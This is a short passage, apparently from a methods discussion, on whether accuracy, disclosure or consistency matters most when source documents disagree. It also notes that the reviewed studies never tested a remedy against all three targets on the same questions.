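Whether accuracy or disclosure matters more depends on why the documents disagree. Consistency is useful in either case and is the easiest to measure, because measuring it doesn't require a correct answer. None of these studies tested a remedy against all three targets on the same questions, so a remedy that improved one could have worsened another without the study detecting it.
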